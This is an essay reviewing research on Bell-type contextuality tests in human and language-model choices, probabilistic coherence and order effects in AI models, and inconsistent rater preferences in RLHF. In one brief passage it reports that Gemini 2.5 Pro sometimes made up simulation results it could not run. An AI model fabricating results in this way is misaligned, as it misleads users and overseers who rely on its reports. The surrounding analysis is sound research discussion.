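In 2011, Aerts and colleagues ran the best-known test of this kind on people. They asked 81 participants to choose a good example of "The Animal Acts", where "acts" meant making a sound. The animals were either a horse and a bear (A) or a tiger and a cat (A′), and the sounds were either growls and whinnies (B) or snorts and meows (B′). Horse, tiger, growls and snorts score +1, and the others −1. *Identifying Quantum Structure in AI Language* (Aerts, Aerts Arguëlles and colleagues, 2025) reprints the results.

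| Pair of choices | Share choosing each phrase | Average product |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | horse growls 4.9%, horse whinnies 63.0%, bear growls 25.9%, bear whinnies 6.2% | −0.778 |
| A and B′ | horse snorts 59.3%, horse meows 2.5%, bear snorts 29.6%, bear meows 8.6% | 0.358 |
| A′ and B | tiger growls 77.8%, tiger whinnies 8.6%, cat growls 8.6%, cat whinnies 4.9% | 0.654 |
| A′ and B′ | tiger snorts 14.8%, tiger meows 8.6%, cat snorts 9.9%, cat meows 66.7% | 0.630 |

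The CHSH value is 0.630 + 0.654 + 0.358 + 0.778 = 2.42, and the excess over 2 is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.017). Aerts and colleagues conclude that the concepts "animal" and "acts" are entangled, because their meanings are too closely connected to be described separately. *Entanglement in Cognition violating Bell Inequalities Beyond Cirel'son's Bound* (2021) reports a value of 2.79 for a repeat of the experiment.

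The main objection is that the data fail no-signalling by a wide margin. As Cervantes and Dzhafarov (2017) point out in *Snow Queen is Evil and Beautiful*, participants chose the tiger 86 per cent of the time when the sounds were growls and whinnies, but only 23 per cent when they were snorts and meows. The preference shifted because tigers growl and cats meow. Someone who always chose the most natural phrase (the horse whinnies, the horse snorts, the tiger growls, the cat meows) would score 4, well above the quantum limit, using only ordinary knowledge of animals.

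According to Tull and Ozawa, Aerts replies that a failure of the no-signalling condition doesn't prove that a signal passed, and that physicists should study such failures in their own experiments. He treats the two choices as a single entangled measurement of the whole phrase. This description is consistent, but Bell's theorem no longer applies to it. A classical model can also treat the phrase as a single choice among four options, with the observed shares as its probabilities.

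Aerts and colleagues also rely on a proof by the philosopher Itamar Pitowsky that a CHSH violation rules out a single joint distribution for all four choices. The proof is correct, but the Bell test adds nothing here because the tiger's two percentages already rule out such a distribution, just as an order effect does.

Tull and Ozawa discuss two more human experiments that break the inequality. In one, participants chose examples of "two different wind directions", which gave a CHSH value of 2.48. In the other, Bruza and colleagues primed people with one sense of each word in phrases such as "ring pen", then asked them to interpret the phrase. The value for "ring pen" is 2.60. Both datasets fail no-signalling too. Tull and Ozawa leave open whether any human data could satisfy no-signalling and still break the inequality.

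### Subtracting direct influence

The psychologists Ehtibar Dzhafarov and Janne Kujala developed a theory called Contextuality-by-Default for data that fail no-signalling. They treat the choice between tiger and cat as a different variable in each setting, and calculate how often the two variables could match if the same people made both choices. Since 86 per cent chose the tiger in one setting and 23 per cent in the other, at most 37 per cent could choose the same animal both times. If all four choices can reach their highest possible matching rates together, given the observed pairs, direct influence is enough to explain the data. Otherwise the data show contextuality, a dependence on what else is asked that goes beyond direct influence.

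For four pairs of choices, the test reduces to a simple sum:

contextuality = CHSH value − 2 − direct influence.

The CHSH value is the largest value we can get by changing which of the four averages has the minus sign. The direct influence is the sum of how much the average score for each choice changes when the other choice on offer changes. The scores are +1 and −1, so a change of 63 percentage points for the tiger counts as 1.26. The data are contextual only if the result is above zero.

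| Experiment | CHSH value | Direct influence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The Animal Acts", 2011 | 2.42 | 3.78 | −3.36 |
| Wind directions | 2.48 | 0.68 | −0.20 |
| "Ring pen" | 2.60 | 1.20 | −0.60 |
| Snow Queen, correct answers | 4.00 | 1.55 | 0.45 |
| Snow Queen, all answers | 3.35 | 1.07 | 0.28 |

Before the Snow Queen experiment, no behavioural dataset that researchers had tested this way had shown contextuality, and Dzhafarov and his colleagues had suggested that human answers might never show it. Cervantes and Dzhafarov designed the experiment to make the CHSH value as large as possible. They told 1,799 online workers about four characters from Hans Christian Andersen's story: Gerda (beautiful and kind), the Troll (unattractive and evil), the Snow Queen (beautiful and evil) and the old Finn woman (unattractive and kind). Each worker chose a character from one of two pairs (Gerda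 or the Troll, the Snow Queen or the Finn woman) and a trait from one of two pairs (beautiful or unattractive, kind or evil). The trait had to fit the character in the story.

Anyone who follows these instructions pairs Gerda with "beautiful" and "kind", and the Snow Queen with "beautiful" but also "evil". Three of the averages are then +1 and the fourth is −1, which gives a CHSH value of 4. The workers' preferences among the correct pairs determine the direct influence, which was small enough to leave a positive result, both for correct answers alone and for all answers (99.99 per cent interval 0.008 to 0.506).

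Cervantes and Dzhafarov show that the story doesn't force this result. Shifting each share of correct answers by seven percentage points could bring the total just below zero. If the preferences were random, about two thirds of such datasets would show no contextuality.

That answers the worry about the design, but the result is still weak evidence about how people think. Suppose everyone tossed a coin to decide between the two correct descriptions. Each character and each trait would come up half the time in every setting, so the direct influence would be zero and the result would be 2, the highest possible. Neither classical nor quantum physics allows that result for separated particles, but a person can produce it with a coin and a list of four characters because both choices are on the same screen. The theory counts an influence as direct only if it changes how often people give each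 answer overall, and they can coordinate two answers without changing that. Cervantes and Dzhafarov say that "direct influence" is a mathematical term and not the name of a psychological mechanism.

*True Contextuality Beats Direct Influences in Human Decision Making* (2018) addresses another criticism, that choosing a character and choosing a trait are too different. As its title indicates, it again reports contextuality. The coin argument applies to any experiment in which people see both choices at once and follow a rule about which answers go together.

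The theory also has a version for two questions asked in both orders. Kang shows that such answers are contextual only if the difference in disagreement between the orders is greater than the two order effects combined. The QQ equality sets that difference to zero, so a poll that fits the standard quantum model perfectly can't be contextual. The baseball poll broke the equality, but it wasn't contextual either, because its difference was 0.151 and its order effects add up to 0.25.

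### "The Animal Acts" on ChatGPT and Gemini

Busemeyer remarked to Cervantes and Dzhafarov that the respondents in such a test needn't be people. Aerts and colleagues have since given "The Animal Acts" to two language models, ChatGPT and Gemini. When the researchers led the models through the choices in conversation, both scored 4. They then had each model repeat the choices 81 times, over eight sessions. With a prompt that encouraged imagination and originality, ChatGPT scored 2.25 and Gemini 2.12. Without it, ChatGPT scored 3.09 and Gemini 4.

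The published shares for ChatGPT allow the same correction as for people. With the imaginative prompt, the direct influence is 3.75, far more than the excess of 0.25. With the plain prompt it is about 4.9, compared with an excess of 1.09. (The table for the plain prompt lists 22 per cent under "cat whinnies", but the reported score is correct only if those answers were "cat growls". The data aren't contextual on either reading.)

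ChatGPT and Gemini run on ordinary computers. To write a reply, a language model uses the text so far to calculate a probability for each possible next piece, picks one and adds it to the end. This is a Markov model whose state is the text, much like the list of answers in Tull and Ozawa's proof. A score of 4 therefore can't be evidence of a non-classical mechanism, whether it comes from such a program or from a person. The score does show that the program isn't reading its answers from a fixed table with one entry for "tiger or cat" and another for "snorts or meows".

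Aerts and colleagues argue that meaning itself has a quantum structure, and that human and artificial cognition have converged on it. They don't claim that the computers use quantum physics. The scores fit their view, but they also fit a simpler explanation. The models learned from human writing that cats meow and horses whinny, and answers that reflect these associations will tend to violate the inequality.

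Agostino, Le Thien and colleagues (2025), in *A quantum semantic framework for natural language processing*, tested language models on ambiguous expressions. They found average CHSH values from 1.2 to 2.8 and interpreted those above 2 as a sign of non-classical contextuality. That interpretation has the same problem, because a classical program produced the answers.

### Apples, strawberries and pronouns

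Lo, Sadrzadeh and Mansfield (2024), in *Quantum-Like Contextuality in Large Language Models*, ran a much larger test on BERT, a language model that fills in missing words. One of their examples begins "There is an apple and a strawberry" and continues in one of three ways, with a blank for BERT to fill:

- The (blank) is red and the same one is round.
- The (blank) is round and the same one is sweet.
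- The (blank) is sweet and the other one is red.

No assignment of the adjectives to the fruits makes all three sentences true. If the red one is round and the round one is sweet, then the red one is also sweet, so the sweet one can't be the other fruit. Lo and colleagues built 51,966,480 sets of sentences like these, using nouns and adjectives from the Simple English Wikipedia. By the Contextuality-by-Default test, 71.1 per cent of the sets were contextual. By a stricter test, which requires BERT to give each noun a probability of between about 42 and 58 per cent in all three sentences, 0.148 per cent were.

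The contradiction comes from the words "same" and "other", which the researchers wrote. BERT supplies only the probability of each noun. A program that ignored the adjectives and filled every blank by tossing a coin would pass both tests with the highest possible score. A program with a strong bias towards one noun would also pass the first test. If it chose "apple" 99 per cent of the time in all three sentences, the direct influence would be 1.96, just under the limit of 2. BERT often gave the same noun the higher probability in all three sentences, so most of the results lie close to that limit.

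Lo and colleagues found more contextuality when the two nouns had similar meanings. Among the 1 per cent of noun pairs that were most similar, the share of contextual cases rose to 81.8 per cent on the looser test and 0.50 per cent on the stricter one. They see this as a hint that quantum methods may help with language tasks. But BERT will tend to give similar nouns similar probabilities, and even odds make a case more likely to count as contextual on the stricter test.

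Kumar, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Failure of contextual invariance in large language models*, used a task in which the models' own answers matter more. Five openly available models had to choose "she" or "he" for sentences such as "The technician told the customer BLANK could pay in cash." Sometimes a preceding sentence referred to the technician as "she" or "he". The technician's gender is no evidence of the customer's, yet it strongly affected the choice, especially when the first pronoun was feminine. Without the preceding sentence, the choices of four of the five models correlated with human stereotypes about the roles, but most of these correlations disappeared when it was included.

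This is direct influence, and it is a warning for anyone who measures a model's bias with isolated sentences. Kumar and colleagues also report contextuality in 19 to 52 per cent of the sentence pairs, depending on the model. They conclude that in these cases the model has no stable bias for the first sentence to shift, and forms a new bias in each context.

This second result is doubtful. The test needs the average product of the two pronouns' scores, but the formula in the appendix multiplies their separate averages instead. Let those averages be a and b in one order of the sentences, and c and d in the other. The formula compares the size of ab − cd with the direct influence, |a − c| + |b − d|. But

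ab − cd = a(b − d) + d(a − c),

and since a and d lie between −1 and 1, this can never be larger than the direct influence. As printed, the formula would find no contextuality in any data, so the reported percentages must come from some other calculation. The experimenters also chose the first pronoun themselves, whereas the theory assumes that both answers come from the respondent.

The percentages also depend on the order of the options. For OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, more than a quarter of the pairs counted as contextual when the masculine pronoun came first, but only 3 per cent did when the feminine one came first. Kumar and colleagues had no human results for comparison and suggest collecting some. Kang applied the two-question version of the test to a small model, Qwen3-4B, and found no pair of questions that was definitely contextual.

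## Language models given the Linda problem and the order test

Language models learn by predicting text that people wrote, so they could pick up the conjunction fallacy from the human judgements in it. But that text also includes many explanations of the Linda problem, and a model could learn the right answer from these without learning the rule that two things together are never more probable than either one alone.

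In 2023, Marcel Binz and Eric Schulz gave classic psychology problems to OpenAI's GPT-3 and found several human-like errors. Thilo Hagendorff and colleagues reported the same year that ChatGPT avoided most of the intuitive errors that earlier models had made on trick questions. But in 2024, Gaurav Suri and colleagues still found conjunction errors in GPT-3.5. That year, Jian-Qiao Zhu, a psychologist who helped develop the Bayesian Sampler, and Thomas Griffiths asked models for probabilities instead of choices. The answers broke the rules of probability in ways that resembled people's errors.

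Newer models do better on well-known problems about beliefs. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, gave sixteen problems to twelve models released by 2024, 100 times each. Ten of the problems concerned beliefs, including one on the conjunction rule. Gemini 1.5 Pro gave mostly rational answers to all ten, its smaller version to five and its predecessor to two. On the other six problems, which concerned preferences, more advanced models answered more like humans. Claude 2 gave mostly human-like answers to one of these and Claude 3 Opus to four. Bini and colleagues suggest that training on human feedback makes a model's preferences more human, while more data and computing power help it find statistical truths. However, the problems came from well-known papers, so memorised answers could also explain the improvement.

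### An original and an edited conjunction problem

Jev, a model from the company TypeSafe, reads a description of a case and a question with fixed options, and returns a probability for each option instead of text. Other software can then act on these probabilities. TypeSafe calls Jev a "System One" model, after the psychologists' term for fast, intuitive thinking. This led Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026), in *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, to test it for the biases of human intuition.

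The researchers submitted an original conjunction problem and an edited version 500 times each, half with the options in reverse order. In both, the model must judge whether a person is more likely to have a certain occupation, or to have that occupation and belong to an activist group. Jev answered the original correctly all 500 times and the edited version incorrectly all 500 times.

These counts make the evidence look stronger than it is. *Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) reports that when Jev was sent identical questions twice, its probabilities differed by only 0.012 on average. So 500 responses to one problem are more like one answer recorded 500 times than 500 separate tests, and any difference between the two texts could explain the result.

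Imperatrice and colleagues therefore wrote 30 more problems, varying the subject, the plausibility of the added detail, the wording, the grammar and the language. Jev broke the conjunction rule in 54 per cent of 15,000 responses. It was always wrong on nine problems, always right on eleven, and wrong in about 72 per cent of responses on the other ten. Guessing would also give an error rate of about half, but it would not make Jev consistently right or wrong on 20 problems. The 54 per cent mostly reflects how many hard and easy problems the researchers happened to write. They did not isolate what makes a problem hard for Jev.

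### Memorised answers and reported confidence

One explanation is that Jev learned the answer to the original problem together with its wording, though Imperatrice and colleagues say their results don't establish this. Changing a familiar text does not always cause Jev to fail, since it chose the right answer every time on three adapted trick questions, such as a version of the puzzle about overtaking the runner in second place.

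Experiments on other models make memorisation more plausible. In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) edited famous puzzles to make them trivial. In the original version of one puzzle, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons, and when two of different colours meet, both turn into the third colour. The chameleons can never all become the same colour. In the easy version there are 15 purple ones, so they can, because each purple chameleon can meet a yellow one and both turn maroon. Models that solved the original puzzles often failed the easy versions, sometimes by repeating steps from the original solution. Every model did better when the researchers kept the easy logic but changed the story, for example to football fans who switch teams. Since the models could handle the logic, the original story must have triggered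 the wrong solution.

Jev's failure is different because the edited conjunction problem has the same kind of right answer as the original, so a memorised answer would have helped if Jev had applied it. If memorisation explains the failure, what Jev learned must have been too closely tied to the original wording to apply to the edited problem.

Jev's reported confidence was higher for its wrong answer to the edited problem than for its right answer to the original. When there are two options, its confidence is 2p − 1, where p is the probability it gives the option it chose. On the edited problem it gave the wrong option a probability of 97 to 98 per cent, for a confidence of 94 to 95 per cent. On the original it gave the right option 94 per cent when that option came first and 87 per cent when it came second, for confidences of 87 and 73 per cent.

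TypeSafe trains Jev's probabilities to be calibrated, which means about 90 per cent of the answers given a probability of 90 per cent should be right. Calibration can hold across thousands of varied questions even if one kind of question always produces confident errors. A program that passed only low-confidence cases to a person would not have caught the mistake on the edited problem.

Li and colleagues found smaller errors when they asked Jev in several ways about the labels of 160 texts, each of which had exactly one of three possible labels. The probabilities of "the label is X" and "the label is not X" should add up to 1, and their sum was off by 0.064 on average. When asked about the three labels separately, Jev gave probabilities that added up to 1.14 on average, and to more than 1 for 159 of the 160 texts.

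Costello and Watts's noise formula, which pulls every judgement towards 0.5, fits part of this pattern. With d = 0.14, it predicts an average of 0.380 for a single label and 0.620 for "either of the other two". Jev's averages were 0.380 and 0.624. But the formula also predicts 0.620 for "not X", where Jev's average was 0.674. Jev's answers also hardly vary between repeats, so any pull towards the middle doesn't come from random misreading.

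### Current models, with and without step-by-step reasoning

General-purpose models can write out intermediate steps before they answer, which may let them identify and apply a rule. Imannezhad and colleagues tested GPT-5 on the conjunction rule, the corresponding rule for "or", and the rule that the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 1. Li and colleagues cite a comparison with human judges in which GPT-5 followed the last rule almost perfectly. In the 2020 election survey, people's probabilities for opposite outcomes added up to about 1.2.

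A harder test is the law of total probability, which Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, applied to seven recent models. One problem concerns reports that a textile plant will or won't close. Some of the reports come from a newspaper that may be careful or careless, and its past record gives a clue. The model estimates the probability of closure, the probability that the newspaper is careful, and the probability of closure in each case. Each question goes into a separate conversation, so the model can't see its other answers. For this problem the exact figures are

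0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307,

and a consistent model's own figures should satisfy the same equation, even if they are inaccurate.

The table shows the gap between each model's direct answer and the weighted average of its other answers. The gaps are in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p). For probabilities near one half, a gap of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points. The persistent gap is what remains after Potash removed the variation between three wordings of the same question. Its calculation gives extra weight to large errors, so it can exceed the average gap.

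| Model | Average gap | Persistent gap | Reasoning tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 | 400 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 500 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 | 16,900 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 7,200 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 | 4,400 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 6,700 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 1,100 |

The two best models were inconsistent by less than two percentage points on average. All seven were nearly perfect on most problems that stated every probability, since these only require calculation. The largest gaps came from problems that described the probabilities in words and asked how likely it was that several claims were all true. On these, Haiku's average gap was 0.80 in log-odds, equivalent to the difference between 50 and 69 per cent.

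Such a claim is a conjunction, so a model with a human-like bias should rate it too high compared with its parts. Haiku and DeepSeek tended to do this, but Gemini tended to rate it too low. The models therefore don't share the kind of bias that the quantum and noise accounts try to explain in people.

More reasoning did not make the answers more consistent. The two best models wrote the least, and the gap didn't change reliably when different wordings of a question led a model to write more or less. But every model in the test did some reasoning, so these results don't show what happens without any.

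Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) did switch reasoning off in *From Prompts to Posteriors*. They invented classes of proteins, gave models the exact probabilities of various measurements for each class, and asked them to update their beliefs after each result. Without reasoning, the models' final probability for the true class was over 30 percentage points lower than the exact calculation. With reasoning, Gemma-4-31B matched the exact calculation.

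*The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026) seems to contradict this. It compared reasoning and non-reasoning versions of models from four families on 30 management decisions, which covered six biases but not the conjunction fallacy. Reasoning did not reliably reduce the effect of irrelevant information. The only bias that appeared in the human direction was anchoring, in which an irrelevant number pulls an estimate towards it. The models in this study are older, and GPT-5.1 wrote only about 117 reasoning tokens per answer however many Kraishan allowed. The tasks also differ, because a model can calculate the answer to a protein problem, but a management decision involves no calculation that would reveal the irrelevant number's influence.

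### The order of questions and of answers

If language models reproduced human survey answers closely enough, they might also satisfy the QQ equality, under which the answers to two questions disagree equally often whichever question comes first. Kang tested this on the small model Qwen3-4B with 18 pairs of questions. Ten pairs came from published surveys, three were versions of these with different names, and five were new. Kang recorded the probability the model gave each possible first answer, entered each answer into the conversation in turn, and then recorded the probabilities for the second question.

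Thirteen pairs broke the equality and five satisfied it, but neither result is much evidence of how the model produces its answers. For 17 of the 18 pairs, more than half of the readings put over 99 per cent of the probability on one answer. A respondent who is certain of every answer either gives different answers to the two questions in a given order or doesn't, so the difference between the two orders can only be 0, 1 or −1. Many mechanisms could produce any of these values.

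The equality held trivially for one pair of questions, because the model's two answers never disagreed in either order. In one order the model always answered no to both questions. In the other it answered yes to both 39 per cent of the time and no to both the rest of the time, which is a large order effect. Telling the model to answer as a survey respondent did not help much, as its answers to seven of eight pairs remained nearly certain.

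Kang also swapped which answer was labelled A and which B. For a pair from 1997, this changed the difference in disagreement from −0.56 to 0.92. In four of the 13 pairs with lettered answers, the swap changed whether the equality held. Kang's readings all came from one model, whereas a poll combines the answers of many people with different views. Kang suggests using a mixture of models or simulated people in future tests, but the results would then depend partly on the mixture chosen.

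The order of the options within a question has a clearer effect. Kang cites a study in which Rupprecht and colleagues put World Values Survey questions to 18 models in 334,800 simulated interviews. Almost all the models favoured options near the end of the list (a recency bias). *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite on a different set of opinion questions. Three older models chose the first option 77 to 79 per cent of the time, compared with 37 per cent expected by chance.

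Order matters even more when a model acts as a judge, for instance by choosing the better of two answers to the same request. In the *CogBias* tests, the choice depended on which answer came first in 30 per cent of comparisons for GPT-4o-mini, 56 per cent for Llama 3.3 and 66 per cent for Qwen2.5.

Jev favours the first option on some tasks and the second on others. On the 30 conjunction problems, it was right 52 per cent of the time when the right answer came first and 40 per cent when it came second. But when choosing between two safety programmes, it picked the one that prevented more harm in 65.6 per cent of responses when that programme came first and 99.6 per cent when it came second. A fixed correction for position would therefore improve some of its answers and make others worse.

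These inconsistencies haven't prevented AI systems from forecasting well. AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (October 2026) that AI systems had taken the top two places in September's Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines that no AI had won before. The contest rewards accuracy, so a system whose forecasts for related events are slightly inconsistent can still win if each is closer to the outcome than its rivals' forecasts. The people it competes against are inconsistent too.

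### Remedies and how well they work

A coherence check tests whether a model's answers to related questions fit together, so it needs no answer key. Potash found that such checks help to identify unreliable answers. When the direct answer and the weighted average were far apart, the direct answer's error was 2.2 to 4.8 times as large as when they nearly agreed. Part of this difference is inevitable, because two very different estimates of the same probability can't both be accurate. The check also doesn't show which estimate is more accurate. When the two were far apart, the weighted average was closer to the truth in 64 per cent of cases for Gemini but only 28 per cent for Haiku. Using the weighted average for every question would have made most of the models' answers less accurate overall.

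Asking the related questions in one conversation can reduce the inconsistency. Filbry and colleagues asked models for probabilities of future events and looked for sets of bets that would guarantee the model a loss. With separate conversations, they found such bets in more than half of the scenarios for nearly every combination of model and rule. Within one conversation, the rate fell to 10 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma. Each model's earlier answers were part of its input, so it could match later answers to them, which makes the set consistent but not necessarily more accurate. Putting ten questions in one request did not help Jev, whose average error on opposite statements stayed at 0.064.

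Averaging over both orders of the options removes any advantage that comes from position alone. If a judging model changes its choice when the order changes, the average will be close to a tie, which shows that the judgement is unreliable. But averaging can't correct an answer that is wrong in both orders. On the edited conjunction problem, Jev's average probability for the right answer would still be only about 2.5 per cent. Averaging repeated calls in the same order does even less, lowering Jev's error on opposite statements from 0.064 to 0.063.

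Instructions have mixed effects. Bini and colleagues made models' answers modestly more rational by telling them to think like a rational investor who maximises expected utility. Kraishan asked models to restate every number in the problem before answering, which reduced anchoring on all five problems that tested it, though five are too few for a firm conclusion. In the *CogBias* tests, prompts against bias made choices depend much less on position but lowered accuracy on judgement problems by 4.4 per cent. The same researchers also tried activation steering, which changes a model's internal activity directly. It reduced biased responses by 26 to 32 per cent, but one model lost up to 19 percentage points on tests of other abilities.

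Training could make the probabilities themselves more consistent. The research organisation LawZero proposes to train a model called Scientist AI with a penalty for inconsistent probabilities. In *Bayesian teaching enables probabilistic reasoning in large language models* (2026), Qiu and colleagues trained models to update their beliefs by Bayes's rule. Training for calibration alone did not make Jev fully consistent. Its error on opposite statements was only 0.064. The error of Qwen3.8-27B, a general model, was 0.122 when it wrote out its probabilities and 0.293 when Li and colleagues read them from its next-word predictions. But Jev broke the conjunction rule in more than half of the responses to the 30 problems.

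Where the probabilities are known, a model may not need special training. Filbry and colleagues also made a version of the protein task that has no exact formula. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the need for a simulation, but sometimes made up the results when it had no way to run one. When it could run Python code, it wrote a working simulation and came close to the correct probabilities.

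## Learning what people want from inconsistent choices

Developers train most language-model assistants partly on people's choices between answers, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). If the order of two answers or the presence of a third changes which one people choose, the training data will contain that effect, but the usual formula for learning from the data doesn't account for it.

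### From choices to scores

In RLHF, a language model writes two answers to the same request and a rater picks the better one. Developers use many such comparisons to fit a reward model, a second neural network that scores an answer to a request. They then train the language model to write answers that score highly, with a penalty for straying too far from how it wrote before.

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) derives the standard reward model from a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, the probability that a rater picks A is

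P(A over B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A))).

Equal scores give answer A a 50 per cent chance of being chosen, a gap of 1 in A's favour gives 73 per cent, and a gap of 2 gives 88 per cent. Developers know the choices but not the scores, so they adjust the network until its scores make the raters' choices as probable as possible. For a single pair of answers, the best-fitting gap is the natural logarithm of the odds of choosing A. If 73 per cent of raters pick A, the gap is ln(0.73 ÷ 0.27), or about 1.

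The Bradley–Terry formula assumes that each answer to a request has one score, the same for every rater on every day. The chance that a rater picks one answer over another depends only on the gap between their scores, not on their order or on what other answers are available. Raters sometimes pick the lower-scoring answer, but only at random, and more often when the gap is small. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) cites proofs that, if choices follow the formula, fitting it to enough of them recovers the true scores.

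Systems that infer goals from behaviour, such as a robot that watches people drive, usually make a similar assumption. They model the person as a noisily rational chooser, who picks each action with a probability proportional to e^(β × value). When β, the rationality parameter, is zero, the person chooses at random, and as it grows they pick the best action more reliably. With two options, this is the Bradley–Terry formula with the gap in value multiplied by β. Developers normally use one fixed β, and so treat every mistake as the same kind of noise.

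### Order and other options

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that 70 per cent of raters prefer answer A when it comes first, but only 40 per cent do when it comes second. If each order occurs equally often, the pooled figure is 55 per cent, which gives a score gap of ln(0.55 ÷ 0.45) = 0.20. That gap describes neither condition, because the gap would be 0.85 when A comes first and −0.41 when it comes second.

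A developer who recorded which answer came first could add a bonus for that answer. A gap of 0.22 and a bonus of 0.63 reproduce both percentages, since 0.22 + 0.63 = 0.85 and 0.22 − 0.63 = −0.41. But two adjustable numbers can fit any two percentages, so the fit doesn't show that the order effect is an error added to a stable preference. As in the Clinton–Gore poll, reading one answer may change what people think of the other.

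Random ordering stops an answer from gaining an advantage by always coming first. If the bonus for coming first is the same for both answers, the better one still wins more than half of the comparisons, so the ranking stays correct, but the measured gap shrinks. With a true gap of 1 and a bonus of 2, the better answer wins 95 per cent of the time when first and 27 per cent when second, and the pooled gap is only 0.45. Random ordering also doesn't correct biases that depend on the answer itself, such as a preference for long or confident answers, because they favour the same answer in either position.

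A network that reads two replies together can develop its own order bias, even when trained on randomly ordered data. In *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (2026), position affected one such network's scores 1.5 times as much as content did. Most reward models avoid this by scoring each reply separately.

It is unclear how much the order of AI answers affects the people who rate them. In an old experiment with four identical pairs of stockings, shoppers chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. But when raters in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) judged the same two responses again in reverse order, no rating moved by more than one point on a five-point scale. These raters were judging similarity, though, and people may be more consistent about similarity than about which answer they prefer.

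People's choices also depend on which other options are available. *RLHF and IIA* (2023) uses the example of three messages, "dog", "cat" and "feline". Suppose half of people choose "dog" over "cat", so the two have equal scores. If "feline" is added with the same score as "cat", the formula's version for several options gives each message a third of the choices. But people who want "dog" would still pick it, leaving "cat" and "feline" to share the other half. *DeepHalo* (2026) describes a choice model that adjusts each option's score according to the other options present. It can represent the decoy effect, in which adding a clearly worse version of an option makes that option more attractive. Estimating these adjustments requires choices from varied sets of options, but RLHF raters usually see only two answers at a time.

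Even when raters compare only two answers at a time, a third answer can affect the scores of the other two. If three raters rank three answers A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, then two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) points out that no reward model can represent such a cycle. The best Bradley–Terry fit gives all three answers the same score and predicts an even split for every pair, although each rater is consistent. In a simulation in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), a model trained on comparisons of two answers favoured the one that most raters preferred. When the data also included comparisons with a third answer, the model switched almost entirely to the other of the original two, because a score sums up how an answer does against all its rivals.

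*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) builds on a model that can represent cycles because it calculates a preference for each pair of answers instead of a score for each answer. The model has only one preference per pair, so it can't represent a preference that changes with which answer the rater reads first. It also can't distinguish between a 60 per cent preference that arises because every rater leans slightly towards A and one that arises because 60 per cent of raters always choose A. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that comparisons of two answers can't identify such a mixture of raters, and that developers would need rankings of three or more answers.

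### How consistently raters choose

Ten participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) compared pairs of answers to questions they had once asked ChatGPT, then judged 75 of the same pairs again three days later. They preferred the same answer both times in 68 per cent of cases. The rate was 74 per cent when they had first called one answer much better, and 59 per cent when they had called it slightly better.

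Random error could explain why people sometimes choose differently when given the same options again. Someone who picks A with probability 0.8 on each occasion makes the same choice twice with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. The Bradley–Terry formula allows for such reversals, especially between answers with similar scores. Evidence against the formula has to show that choices change with something it leaves out.

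*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) looked for such shifts in two public datasets of ratings on 100-point scales. In PRISM, where people rate AI answers, the same person's scores for nearly identical exchanges differed by at least 15 points in 20 per cent of 683 cases. One person scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful requests are, the figure was 36 per cent of 673 cases, but this includes four pairs of requests in which one was more harmful than the other, so some difference was correct. For the three pairs that meant the same thing, 29 per cent of people's ratings differed by more than 15 points, and 17 per cent by more than 30. One person rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems 100 in one wording and 0 in another.

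Chance could also produce differences like these, unless most people's ratings move in the same direction. Ghafouri and colleagues' stronger evidence is that the inconsistency does not average out. The more consistent half of the PluriHarms raters rated harm 13 points higher than the other half did, and removing the least consistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6 per cent of requests. The scale may explain part of this, since someone who rates nearly everything above 90 has no room to be inconsistent by 15 points. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing these raters would produce a better reward model. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) suggests that the state raters are in while they work is another source of one-sided error, and proposes an audit to look for it.

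Asking raters to explain their choices is a poor safeguard. In *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), 50 people picked the better of two AI answers and then justified their choice. In 200 cases, the justification page showed the rejected answer as the chosen one. Participants didn't report the swap in 91 per cent of these cases, and some praised details of the answer they had rejected. Since the swap came after the choice, the experiment doesn't show that the original choices were wrong.

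Wu also trained reward models after reversing some of the choices at random. Reversing 16 per cent of them halved the average gap between chosen and rejected answers for a small model, while halving it for a larger model took 33 per cent. Yet reversing 10 per cent lowered the share of pairs ranked correctly by only 0.9 percentage points, because random errors, as in Costello and Watts's noise formula, pull the probability of each preference towards one half but not past it. Concentrating the errors on close calls does much more damage. Reversing the 30 per cent of pairs with the smallest gaps nearly destroyed the signal, and people in the three-day test changed their minds most on close calls.

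### Different goals behind the same behaviour

Suppose raters pick the longer of two answers 65 per cent of the time. They may value detail, or they may mistake length for quality. Both explanations predict the same choices, so collecting more choices won't show which is right. In either case, a reward model trained on these choices will treat length as something people want.

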